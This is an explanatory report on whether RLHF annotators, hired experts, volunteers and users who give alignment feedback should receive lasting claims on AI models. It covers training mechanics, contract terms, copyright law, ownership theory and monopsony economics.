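# Should people who give alignment feedback hold lasting claims on the models they shape?

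## How human feedback shapes a model and what a lasting claim would be

Alignment feedback is human judgement that artificial intelligence (AI) developers use to train how a model behaves. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers gather these comparisons from paid workers, hired professionals, volunteers and users of their products. This report calls all of these people contributors. A contributor typically receives a wage, a fee or nothing, and has no further connection with the model, though its owner may go on earning money from it. A lasting claim would give contributors a right to money or influence that continues after they have given feedback, such as a share of revenue or a vote on how the model behaves.

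### One comparison, step by step

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. It first trains on a vast amount of human writing and learns to imitate it, including the parts that are abusive or false. Developers then train it further to give answers that people want, but nobody can write a formula for qualities such as tact or caution. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies instead on people's ability to recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, people rank answers. Where several people judged the same answers, the developer then combines their rankings. Next, the developer uses the results to build a scoring model. Finally, the scores guide further training of the language model.

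Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine that causes headaches. The model produces two answers. Answer A warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and suggests calling the pharmacist. Answer B is a brief, confident yes. An annotator, someone paid to compare, rate or correct answers, picks A. She may also be able to mark how much better A is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale for this in its early work. But the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that Anthropic reduced each mark to a plain choice of one answer over the other before training on it.

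The scoring model, or reward model, assigns each answer a number *r*. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling, connects the numbers to the choice:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Suppose the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.5 and B at 1.5. The formula gives a 27% chance that a person picks A. The annotator picked A, so training adjusts the reward model to raise that chance. If the scores move to 0.9 and 1.1, the chance rises to 45%. After many similar judgements, the scores might be 2.0 and 0.0, which gives a chance of 88%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both would not change it.

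The size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the prediction was. If the reward model had already given A an 88% chance, the same choice would have adjusted the scores by only about a sixth as much. The effect of one person's comparison therefore depends on how other people's comparisons have already trained the reward model. The scores for all answers come from the same internal settings (the parameters), so her judgement about one medicine also shifts the scores of answers about other medicines, and perhaps about other kinds of risk.

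In the last step, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The annotator does not see these answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusts the language model so that chosen answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. DPO still needs the human comparisons, so Coyne extends almost all of his analysis of RLHF to it.

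Many comparisons are never used in a final model. Lambert describes a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, under which a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early batches than the later ones, while the two sides work out what they want. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. Comparisons also become less useful over time, because they work best when the answers came from the same family of models that the developer is now training. Some pairs need no human judge, such as those in mathematics where a program can mark the correct answer as the chosen one. Anyone who wanted to pay contributors for having shaped a model would first need a record of whose judgements the developer used.

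It is also not entirely clear whose judgement annotators give. They work from detailed instructions, agreed between the vendor and the developer, that spell out priorities and awkward cases. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. Under "extension", they apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. Under "evidence", they supply independent information, either about a fact or about what their community believes. Under "authority", they represent the population, and their choices bind the developer to some degree even where the developer disagrees. A person who applies the company's rulebook has a weaker case for a say over the model than a member of a representative panel, regardless of how much either should be paid.

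### Who gives feedback, and on what terms

**Paid annotators** do routine comparing and rating, often through a vendor or an online marketplace. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, has advertised up to $16 an hour for work that includes reviewing and ranking model answers. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, for example, leaves workers little room for a later claim of any kind. It governs a general marketplace for small online tasks, which has been closed to new customers since July 30, 2026. The agreement treats whatever a worker produces as "work made for hire". The customer owns the work as soon as the worker performs the task, and the worker waives moral rights, which an author can otherwise keep after a sale. If some right fails to pass under local law, the worker assigns it separately, "without the right to any compensation". Amazon may also keep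 the work and use it to improve its machine-learning products. Workers are independent contractors, so they have no access to the customer's retirement plan or other staff benefits.

**Hired experts** are lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals whose knowledge the developer lacks. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI laboratories, pays most of them by the hour and others by the task or on completion of an agreed set of work. None of the contract types it lists includes a share of later revenue. When a project changes how it pays, the new terms never apply to finished work, so the change can neither reduce nor increase experts' pay for that work. Mercor's *Intellectual Property Lawyer* advertisement offered $100 to $120 an hour for both building realistic tasks for models and judging work.

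Mercor's experts sign a confidentiality and inventions assignment agreement. The company uses the same agreement for all contractors and does not remove or amend individual clauses, so a specialist paid six times an annotator's hourly rate has no more room than the annotator to negotiate a royalty. But an expert's contribution can last longer than a single comparison. In *Intellectual Property Expert is no longer accepting applications*, a notice to lawyers, Mercor tells them that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring answers, and a developer can apply it to new answers long after paying the lawyer who wrote it.

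**Volunteers and panel members** give judgements outside ordinary employment. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors answers from two models and asks which is better. Visitors use the models for free. According to Lambert, the business behind the site reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling comparison testing to companies. Arena uses the votes mainly to rank models, so they are alignment feedback only when a developer also trains on them. An organiser selects panel members, often to represent a wider population. They usually receive a flat fee or nothing, though terms vary between panels.

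**Ordinary users** give feedback when they click thumbs up or down, or choose between two chatbot answers. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the company may use feedback "without restriction or compensation to you". Under the same terms, users keep ownership of what they type and also own the answers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define feedback to include rating an answer, and allow the company to use it "without any obligation or other payment to you". So a user may well own the text of a conversation but have no claim based on their feedback about it.

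Unlike paid annotators on these terms, users have a limited power to withdraw: they can opt out of having their conversations used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the opt-out covers only new conversations, and that a thumbs up or down can put the whole conversation into training even after an opt-out. Anthropic has a similar exception for feedback. It also leaves deleted conversations out of future training, but keeps submitted feedback for five years. None of these rights applies to models the company has already trained. Business customers have more protection, because OpenAI does not train on their data unless they opt in.

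### Why authors of training text are a different case

Much of the argument about sharing the returns of AI concerns people who wrote the text that developers use in the first stage of training, rather than people who give feedback. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) counts both groups' work as data labour, which it defines as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". These include labelling images for pay, posting an article that later ends up in a training set, and leaving a trail of clicks. Grouping them makes sense for the paper's purpose, since all these people have little influence over what companies do with the results, but for the question of lasting claims their differences matter more than what they share.

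The first difference between annotators and web authors is that annotators had a contract. Developers trained their models on billions of web pages, usually without any agreement with the authors, although some publishers have since sold licences. Authors can therefore object that developers took their work without permission, whereas annotators, who gave permission and were paid, have to argue that the agreement was unfair or incomplete. Ordinary users are in between, because they accepted terms that few people read.

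An article exists apart from the model, has its own readers, and may be protected by copyright, while a preference for answer A over answer B is made specifically for training and has little use elsewhere. Text supplies most of the model's knowledge and language, and feedback changes which of the possible answers it tends to give. A much smaller amount of feedback can visibly change the model's behaviour, but that does not show that each comparison is worth more than each page of text.

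Li and colleagues also consider whether people know that somebody is capturing their labour, which they call legibility. An author who posted an essay in 2015 could not have withheld it from a language model that did not yet exist, whereas an annotator knows about the task and can, at least in principle, refuse it. Li and colleagues caution that knowing about a task does not always give people the power to refuse it, because crowdworkers who need the income sometimes accept tasks they distrust.

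A finding about authors therefore applies only partly to contributors. Arguments based on copyright or missing consent mostly don't apply, at least to people who signed a contract. Arguments about bargaining power, or about the difficulty of tracing one person's influence on a model, are more likely to apply.

### What a lasting claim could be

Proposals for lasting claims differ in three ways. One is whether the claim gives money or control. Li and colleagues borrow a distinction between two kinds of control: "power-to" is a person's ability to decide about their own data, for example to delete it, and "power-over" is the ability to influence the company that benefits from it. A right to withdraw gives people power-to, while a vote or veto on how the developer uses the model gives them power-over.

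Claims can also be **individual or collective**. A contributor can hold a royalty alone, while a union or a data cooperative (a body that pools its members' data and negotiates over its use) acts for many people. One person's withdrawal rarely affects a developer, and Li and colleagues argue that people gain power over companies only when enough of them act together.

Claims can also be **fixed or dependent on the model's success**. A payment of $50 a year for five years is lasting but fixed. A royalty rises with use or revenue. The value of equity, an ownership share, depends on what the company is worth after its costs and debts. A developer with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in costs would therefore owe a revenue-based royalty but have no profit to divide among its shareholders.

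| Claim | Money or control | Individual or collective | Fixed or dependent on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | Money | Individual, unless a cooperative pools it | Dependent on use or revenue |
| Equity | Money, often with a vote | Individual, or joint through a trust | Dependent on the company's worth |
| Union contract | Mainly money; can restrict uses | Collective | Usually fixed; can include royalties |
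| Vote on the model | Control | Individual ballots, collective result | Fixed |
| Withdrawal right | Control | Individual; stronger when many use it | Fixed |

A union contract belongs in the table only if it creates a lasting claim, meaning that some of its terms outlast the job. Film and television unions, for example, negotiated residuals, which pay performers and writers again when a work is reshown. A contract that only raises hourly wages doesn't qualify.

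People disagree about whether those who give alignment feedback should hold any of these claims. Some think a fair payment at the time of the work is enough. Others think contributors have earned a share of what the model later brings in, and have proposed royalties, equity and worker-owned companies to deliver it. A third group doubts that individual claims would be worth much and wants contributors to bargain together, first over pay and working conditions. Some would give the returns to the public, arguing that a model draws on far more people than those who rated its answers. Others think people who shape a model's behaviour should have a continuing say in it, whether or not they also receive money. Much of the disagreement is about two practical questions: whether anyone can measure what a contributor added, and whether a stake in the model would make people judge its answers more carefully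 or tempt them to favour the answers that earn them more.

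## The case for paying once

On the simplest view, a developer that pays a fair price for someone's judgement owes nothing more, however well the model later does. People sell most kinds of work on these terms. A plumber who installs a restaurant's pipes has no claim on its revenue, and keeps the fee if the restaurant closes.

The case for paying once for alignment feedback is largely a reconstruction. Developers' contracts put it into practice but contain no arguments for it, and the economists and lawyers whose ideas support it wrote mostly about firms in general. The case also depends on the price being fair. Thomson Reuters, the information company, says contracts for data work should include terms such as fair rates, predictable volumes, realistic deadlines, mental-health support and an effective way to complain. A buyer could provide all of these without giving anyone a lasting claim.

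### The worker agreed to the price

The argument from consent holds only if the annotator knew the task and the pay and was free to refuse. If so, the agreement also divided the risks. Developers pay for many comparisons they never use, as Lambert's account of discarded batches shows, and annotators keep that pay. On this view, it would be odd for annotators to keep the full wage when a model fails and also collect a share when it succeeds.

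Some contracts explicitly make the payment final. Under the AI company Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025), fees are "fixed upon project acceptance and not subject to increase", and the annotator has "no rights or interest in any models" trained on the work. Claru's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* has the same wording on fees.

But consent justifies less when one side has little choice. Annotators accept Moonvalley's terms by clicking a button, or just by using the platform. The terms make project details, including pay, confidential, so annotators apparently may not tell one another what a project pays. For some annotators the work is their main income, according to Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation*. Turkopticon, an organisation run by crowdworkers, told the Stanford team about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify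 images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent. And where the work has only one or a few buyers, refusing a poor offer can mean giving up the work altogether.

Agreement alone can't prove that a price is fair. But a low wage doesn't by itself establish a lasting claim, because the obvious remedy is a higher wage. A critic who wants to defend such a claim has to argue either that annotators with more bargaining power would have asked for a share, or that no price set in advance can be fair while nobody knows what the work is worth.

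### Why the law gives annotators no claim

An annotator in the United States would have difficulty making a legal claim on the model, because her work may not have created any rights and she has usually signed away any that it did create.

Contracts often transfer the rights twice. Amazon Mechanical Turk's, for example, labels the work "made for hire" and adds a back-up assignment. *Work Made for Hire … or Not* (2020), a post on a lawyer's blog, explains that only some contractors' work can legally be made for hire, so the contract has to assign the rights to the rest. In California the label can also legally make the contractor an employee, so careful drafters there use only an assignment. Moonvalley's assignment covers annotations, labels and accompanying notes as soon as they are created by the annotator, who also promises not to contest the company's ownership.

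The annotator may have had no copyright to assign. Copyright requires some "spark" of creativity, as the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* explains. An anthology's editor can hold copyright in the order of the stories, but someone who lists data in an obvious order, as in a phone book, cannot. A click on answer A expresses very little, and an annotator who ranks answers by a developer's criteria has chosen neither the answers nor the principle for ordering them. An expert's written rubric has a much better chance of protection. Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, which is about AI-generated work, points out that a "made for hire" label does nothing if there is no copyright to allocate, and the same logic applies to clicks. US law has no separate right in databases either, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), and a model's trained parameters are unlikely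 to be copyrightable. So even the developer's control over its model probably depends more on secrecy and contracts than on copyright.

A dispute about training text shows how much the form of the work matters. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search tool using headnotes from its competitor Westlaw, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In February 2025 a federal judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them, as Legal Tech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw's Copyrights* (2025) reported. ROSS appealed, and one question on appeal was whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's ruling can be copyrighted at all. At the hearing in June 2026 the judges concentrated instead on fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*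 (Ritti and Whitford, 2026). A ruling that headnotes are protected would help the author of a rubric more than someone who clicked on an answer. Even then, the copyright in the headnotes belonged to Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, not to the lawyers it employed to write them.

Some company lawyers treat it as slightly open whether a data supplier could own part of a trained model. A Microsoft template for licensing training data includes a precautionary licence in case some jurisdiction decides, now or later, that the supplier does. The template concerns data in general, but an annotator could also argue for partial ownership.

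### The patient who did not own his cell line

An annotator could also argue, without relying on copyright, that the developer has built a valuable product out of something that was hers. John Moore made this argument about his own cells. In October 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen to treat leukaemia. According to his complaint, his doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to use parts of it for research without telling him. Moore travelled from Seattle several times over the next seven years to give further samples, and when he asked, the defendants told him that the samples had no commercial value. Meanwhile, Golde developed a cell line, a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory, and the university patented it. Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, and he and the university were to receive at least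 $440,000 from that company and a drug maker.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California had to assume that all this was true, since there had been no trial. The majority let Moore sue Golde for hiding his interests but refused to treat the cells as Moore's property. They reasoned that the patented cell line was distinct from the cells in his body, because creating a cell line took skill and usually failed. They also worried about other laboratories, which routinely received copies of cell lines. If a property claim followed the cells, each researcher who used a sample would have bought "a ticket in a litigation lottery".

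Feedback is similar. A comparison is a raw material, the finished model is very different from it, and many businesses build on the model without knowing whose judgements shaped it. Broussard, who dissented in part in *Moore v. Regents of University of California*, answered that if researchers had added most of the value, Moore's damages would be correspondingly small, and the researchers would keep the rewards of their own work. Likewise, a small contribution to a model would justify a small share rather than none.

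The comparison also fails in other ways. An annotator makes judgements on request for a wage, whereas Moore hadn't sold anything, and that weakens her complaint. But her complaint is strengthened by the fact that she did some work, which Moore did not. It is also strengthened because developers hire a specialist whose judgements differ from most people's, whereas the majority stressed that the genetic material the researchers wanted was the same in everyone.

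A bigger difference is that annotators lack the protection the majority thought Moore had without property rights, which was his doctor's duty to tell him about research and financial interests. That duty came from the relationship between doctor and patient, so the university and the companies did not share it, and a developer is more like the companies than the doctor. But annotators may need this protection less often. Broussard noted that people who donate tissue ordinarily consent before anyone has discovered its value, and that Moore's case was unusual because his doctor allegedly knew. A developer is usually as uncertain as the annotator about the value of a single comparison.

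Moore also wanted a court to create a claim that nobody had agreed to. The decision does not prevent two sides from negotiating one. The university already had a policy of sharing patent royalties with Golde and his fellow researcher. A royalty that one developer owed under a contract would not expose other users of the model to lawsuits.

### A wage spares workers the risk

If a lasting claim has to come from a contract, annotators might still be unwise to ask for one. In *The Theory of Labour-Managed Firms and of Profit Sharing*, James Meade (1972) considered what would happen if workers hired capital instead of capital hiring workers. An argument associated with him is that investors can spread their savings over many companies, but workers can't easily spread their effort over many jobs, so it makes sense for investors to bear the risk and for workers to take a wage.

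Suppose an annotator can choose between $100 now and a share with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000. Both are worth $100 on average, but nine times out of ten the share leaves her with nothing for the work. An investor who holds a hundred such shares in unrelated projects has about a three-in-four chance of receiving between $7,000 and $13,000. The investor can therefore take a risk that might leave the annotator unable to pay her rent.

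This is a good argument against replacing her wage with a share, but a weaker one against adding a small share to a full wage. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, offers its own eligible staff equity and benefits on top of a base salary. A developer might cut the wage to pay for the share, and asking annotators would help show whether they would accept that. Those who rate answers for several developers could hold a small share in each, although AI companies' fortunes may well rise and fall together.

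Paying once also carries risks. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, studied 437 comments that Mechanical Turk workers posted about the platform's agreement, and identified rejected work as a major risk. Under the agreement's wording, a customer that rejects a task for good cause owes nothing for it, but ownership passes when the worker performs the task, so the customer can own work it has not paid for. Silberman and Irani (2016), in *Operating an Employer Reputation System*, describe software that sends a task to a third worker when two disagree. The client pays the two who agree and treats the dissenter as wrong. Both papers concern online tasks in general, and the problem could be worse for alignment feedback, where thoughtful people often disagree. Even for accepted work, Moonvalley's terms allow 30 days for review and up to 60 more for payment.

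Meade proposed giving workers more than a wage. P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for Labor–Capital Partnership* describes his plan to give them labour shares, which would earn the same dividend as investors' shares. The company would cancel a worker's labour shares when the worker left, so someone who rated answers for six weeks would have no lasting claim.

### Annotators apply the developer's rules

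A developer could also argue that the judgement it bought was mostly its own, because it wrote the instructions and may check annotators against "gold-standard" answers its designers have already chosen. Coyne calls this role "extension", but he uses the idea to discuss how developers should collect feedback, not what they should pay, so the conclusion about payment is again a reconstruction.

I think this argument proves too little.

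Developers pay annotators to judge the cases that the instructions leave unclear. If the instructions decided every case, a program could apply them. The argument that annotators only follow instructions is even weaker for hired experts, some of whom write the instructions themselves. At most, it supports a smaller share for people who do routine rating.

### Who should own the developer

The last argument is about what happens when people with different aims own something together. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann developed it in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) and restated it in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). He was writing about companies in general, so applying the argument to AI developers is a reconstruction.

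Hansmann calls everyone who supplies a firm or buys from it a patron. Its owners are the people who have both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. Patrons who deal with a firm only by contract face certain costs. The firm may have market power over them, hide information from them, or take advantage once they have committed themselves. If they own the firm, it has much less reason to exploit them. But owners have costs too: they bear risk, supervise managers and have to reach decisions together. Hansmann's test gives ownership to the group *j* for which this total is lowest:

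$$C^{o}_{j} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} C^{c}_{ij}$$

The first term is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm. The second adds up the costs of contracting with each group *i* under that ownership. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year. For simplicity, owners are assumed to have no contracting costs with their own firm.

| Owners | Cost of owning | Contracts with investors | Contracts with annotators | Contracts with users | Total |
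|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investors | 10 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Annotators | 35 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| Users | 50 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 105 |

Investors are the best-suited owners here for two reasons. Training large models takes a great deal of money, and lenders without control risk having managers gamble with it or pay it out to the owners. Investors also want much the same thing, a return on identical shares. Annotators are more divided. A routine rater and a lawyer who writes rubrics might disagree about pay scales or whether to automate routine rating. Users are more numerous still, and differ over price, privacy and what the model should refuse to do. Hansmann suggests that a nonprofit, which has no owners, may work better where customers are too scattered to act as owners.

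Hansmann argues that disagreement damages firms, and his evidence is how far they go to avoid it. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risk. Leading law firms once commonly divided earnings among partners by age, which removed any financial reward for working harder but also gave them less to argue about. Hansmann gives risk less weight than Meade does, because families still run most American grain farms despite volatile prices and little diversification.

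The result depends on the numbers in the table, where annotators would become the cheapest owners if the cost of contracting with them under investor ownership rose from 15 to more than 65. Hansmann argues that existing ownership patterns should generally be efficient, but only where ownership is easy to reassign, and scattered annotators would struggle to buy out an AI developer. OnLabor's *To Reinvent Labor Law, We Should Look to the Roots* responds to doubts about worker ownership by reporting that worker-owned firms survive at significantly higher rates than conventional ones. But such firms may have formed mainly where worker ownership suited the business, so their survival is weak evidence about companies that need as much capital as AI developers.

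Hansmann's test also measures efficiency, not fairness. If investors gained a dollar by paying annotators a dollar less, and nothing else changed, the total cost would stay the same. And the test is about ownership, whereas a royalty is a contract term that need not give annotators any control. Even worker ownership might pass the test in a smaller business. Hansmann finds employee-owned firms mainly in professions such as law and accounting, where the owners do similar work and need little capital. A company that supplies ratings to developers could fit that description far better than the developers do.

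## The case that contributors have earned a share

Hansmann's test measures efficiency, so it cannot show whether contributors deserve more than they receive. People who believe contributors have earned a share usually argue from how much the feedback added, how little bargaining power contributors had when they sold it, or how much work they may lose to the finished model. These arguments often appear together, but they support different payments to different people, and not all of them support a lasting claim.

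### What the feedback added

A developer can earn more from a model trained on feedback than from the same model without it. Contributors gave the feedback, so they caused part of the extra earnings. If people deserve part of the earnings they cause, contributors deserve part of the model's earnings.

It is hard to dispute that feedback contributes to a model's earnings, because even a fairly small amount visibly changes how the model behaves. It is much harder to say how large a share contributors deserve. Suppose a model earns $100 million a year and would earn nothing without any one of four inputs: computing power, engineering, training text and feedback. Each supplier can truthfully say that the whole $100 million depended on them, so together they could claim $400 million. Showing that an input was necessary therefore doesn't determine its supplier's share. Methods exist for dividing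 a total among inputs that depend on one another, but someone has to choose one and defend it. The people who wrote the training text can make the same argument as feedback contributors, which is one reason some people would pay the public instead.

A competitive market pays for each unit of an input roughly what one more unit would add. Suppose a million comparisons together raise a model's earnings by $50 million, but the last one adds only $1 because the reward model could already predict most people's choices. Competing buyers would pay about $1 for each comparison, or $1 million in total. Contributors would receive 2% of what their feedback jointly added, even though nobody had held down the price. Anyone who thinks they deserve much more has to argue against paying people competitive prices, which is a more radical position than complaining that the market isn't competitive.

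The argument from contribution also doesn't settle when contributors should get the money. If everyone knew that a lawyer's rubric would add $20,000 to a model's earnings, the developer could pay her a fair part of that on delivery. A share of revenue is more useful when nobody knows the figure, because the payment adjusts to the result. The argument therefore supports a lasting claim mainly where the value of the work is very uncertain and the contributor can afford to wait.

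### Data as labour

The best-known economic version of these ideas is about the data that people generate online. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) contrast treating this data as capital with treating it as labour. On the first view, data is "natural exhaust" from consumption, which companies may collect and profit from. On the second, it belongs to the people who generate it, and paying them encourages them to supply more and better data. In response to automation, supporters of the first view often propose a universal basic income, while Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hope for new "data jobs" that would provide dignity as well as money.

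Two of its five authors, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, worked at Microsoft. The five worried that very little of the technology industry's income went to workers. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had market values similar to or greater than Walmart's but employed between a tenth and a hundredth as many people. They also thought that free data was often poor. Companies either gave tasks to people who lacked the relevant knowledge or persuaded knowledgeable people to help for nothing while using a product. The paper's examples include feedback on machine translations, which is close to alignment feedback. Developers now pay lawyers and doctors by the hour to judge answers, so the complaint about free data applies less to these experts than to users who click thumbs up.

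Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accept that computing power, programmers, entrepreneurs and network effects also matter, and that nobody has measured what share each should receive. But they doubt that data's share in a competitive market would be negligible. They argue that although more data about any single quantity eventually adds little, more and better data has also let machine learning take on harder tasks, so the value of data may fall slowly or even rise. Feedback from experts seems more likely to keep its value in this way than feedback from routine raters. Another comparison of two answers about headaches mostly confirms what a reward model already predicts, whereas a tax lawyer's rubric may help a developer train a model for work it could not do before.

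Companies get valuable data for nothing, which the paper attributes to both history and market power. Early internet companies offered free services to attract users, then funded them with advertisements targeted using users' data. People became used to the exchange, and few realised that their data was also helping to build AI. The largest companies had little reason to tell them, because people who knew would probably ask for money.

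To change this, the paper looks for what the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called "countervailing power", meaning large institutions that can balance the power of concentrated buyers. It proposes three sources:

- **Competition.** Companies that had less data than Facebook and Google might offer people better terms in order to catch up. The authors doubted that a small company could do this without a large partner.
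- **A data labour union.** It would control companies' access to its members' data, which would make a strike easy to enforce. It could also certify the quality of the data.
- **Government.** New laws could give people more rights over their data, and labour law could cover work that people do while using a product.

The authors thought that all three would have to work together. *Should we treat data as labor?*, their Brookings Institution commentary on the paper, also raises the possibility of a "minimum data wage", but leaves open how one would work when people enjoy what they are doing.

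None of these proposals requires a lasting claim. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues were designing payments based on the marginal value of pieces of data, and a company could make such a payment once. Most workers receive a wage rather than a lasting claim on what they produce. Treating users' data as labour would move users closer to the position of paid annotators.

### One buyer and six annotators

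The argument from exploitation is based on unequal bargaining power. A few developers and vendors buy feedback from many scattered people. Many of these people need the money, and a buyer can easily do without any one of them, so it can pay them less than their work is worth to it. On this view, profiting from someone's weak position is unfair, so the buyer owes contributors the difference.

Many paid annotators seem to be in a weak position. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers find tasks through global platforms, where they operate as independent "work providers". A position paper from the Data Workers' Inquiry, which publishes workers' own accounts of their conditions, finds that these accounts commonly describe insecure work that isolates people from one another.

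But insecurity alone does not show that a buyer pays less than the work is worth. Karl Marx thought capitalists tended to pay workers less than the value they generated. In an extract from *Radical Markets*, Posner and Weyl cite the economist John Roemer's finding that this is very unlikely where employers compete for workers. One would expect such underpayment under monopsony, where one or a few buyers can hold down the price that sellers receive.

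Suppose six annotators could each do work worth $21 an hour to a developer. The least demanding would accept $10 an hour, the next $12, and so on up to $20. The developer has to offer everyone the same wage.

| Annotators hired | Hourly wage needed | Total wages | Value of the work | Left for the developer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $21 | $11 |
| 2 | $12 | $24 | $42 | $18 |
| 3 | $14 | $42 | $63 | $21 |
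| 4 | $16 | $64 | $84 | $20 |
| 5 | $18 | $90 | $105 | $15 |
| 6 | $20 | $120 | $126 | $6 |

If several developers competed, they would outbid each other for annotators until the wage reached about $21 and all six had work. A single developer makes the most profit by hiring three people at $14. A fourth would accept $16, but the developer would then have to give the other three a $2 rise, so hiring her would cost $22 an hour for work worth $21. Three people earn $7 an hour less than they would under competition, and three others have no work even though they would do it for less than it is worth.

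Buyers can have this power even when there are many of them. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define it by how strongly the number of workers responds when one firm changes its wage. If a firm that cuts wages by 10% loses 20% of its workers, this response, called the elasticity of labour supply and written η, is 2. In the basic model, the wage that earns the firm the most is

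$$\text{wage} = \frac{\eta}{1+\eta} \times \text{value of one more worker's output}$$

The lower the elasticity, the less a firm has to pay. Caldwell and colleagues reviewed estimates from many industries and countries. Most were between 1 and 4, with a median of about 2. Under the formula, a firm facing an elasticity of 2 would pay workers two-thirds of what their output is worth.

The figure was far lower on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) used records of hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks from 2014 to 2017 to check whether better-paid tasks disappeared sooner, after allowing for differences between the tasks. They also reanalysed five experiments that varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1. At that elasticity, a customer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the workers, and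 the formula implies that customers would pay workers about 9% of what their work was worth.

That last figure is probably not a good estimate of what workers lost. The formula assumes that firms use all their power over pay and that nothing else affects it, and Caldwell and colleagues warn against inferring underpayment from elasticities alone. Dube and colleagues also studied online tasks in general, on a platform that no longer accepts new customers. A radiologist who can earn a good living in a hospital is in a much stronger bargaining position than someone choosing between small online tasks. The study makes exploitation of routine annotators plausible, but it provides little evidence about experts.

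Even where exploitation is real, higher pay may be a better remedy than a lasting claim. If a law set a minimum wage of $20 an hour, the developer in the example would hire all six annotators, because each would do work worth $21 an hour. If annotators instead received a royalty they valued at $3 an hour, the developer could lower the wage from $14 to $11 and still hire the same three people. Contributors who lack the power to negotiate a fair wage also lack the power to negotiate a fair royalty. And a debt for past underpayment is a fixed sum, which does not grow because the model later becomes popular.

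*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) reports that campaigns for fair conditions focus on a living wage because data workers in the global south often earn less than the minimum wage. That focus left little guidance for Tattle, an organisation that wanted to pay more than a living wage to people whose own experiences informed its safety datasets. Tattle regarded these contributors as experts and had to work out what that should mean for their pay.

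### Training a replacement

The third argument is that contributors may be helping to build their own replacements. For example, a lawyer writes rubrics that teach a model to review contracts. Law firms then use the model instead of hiring lawyers, and she loses income long after the job has ended. Her fee for the rubrics did not cover this loss, so the developer, which profits from replacing her, should keep paying her.

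Annotators may also lose annotation work to AI. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes a growing role for AI in annotation. AI annotators can avoid mistakes that people make when tired or inattentive, but some researchers fear that these systems will replace human perspectives. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped that data work would employ people displaced by automation, which is less likely if AI can do much of that work too.

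The lawyer's freedom to refuse is a weak argument against giving her a share, because her refusal would barely have slowed the model's development. Suppose a developer offers 100 lawyers $5,000 each for their rubrics, and each lawyer's rubrics reduce the future income of every lawyer in the field by $100. Any one of them gains $4,900 by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all 100 accept, each receives $5,000 and loses $10,000, so they all end up worse off even though each made a sensible decision.

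The same example shows a problem with giving the money to contributors. Every other lawyer in the field loses $10,000, and a royalty for the 100 who wrote rubrics would not help them. If the reason for paying is lost work, the developer or the state should pay the people who lost it, whether or not they trained the model.

A lasting claim could still be useful to contributors as insurance, even though Meade's argument about risk suggested that workers should prefer a wage to an uncertain share. A share in a model that replaces your work pays most when you most need the money, whereas a wage for annotation stops when the annotation does. The insurance would be imperfect, because a lawyer who trained one developer's model might lose her job to another developer's model. She could also insure herself by buying shares in AI companies, although many annotators have no savings to invest.

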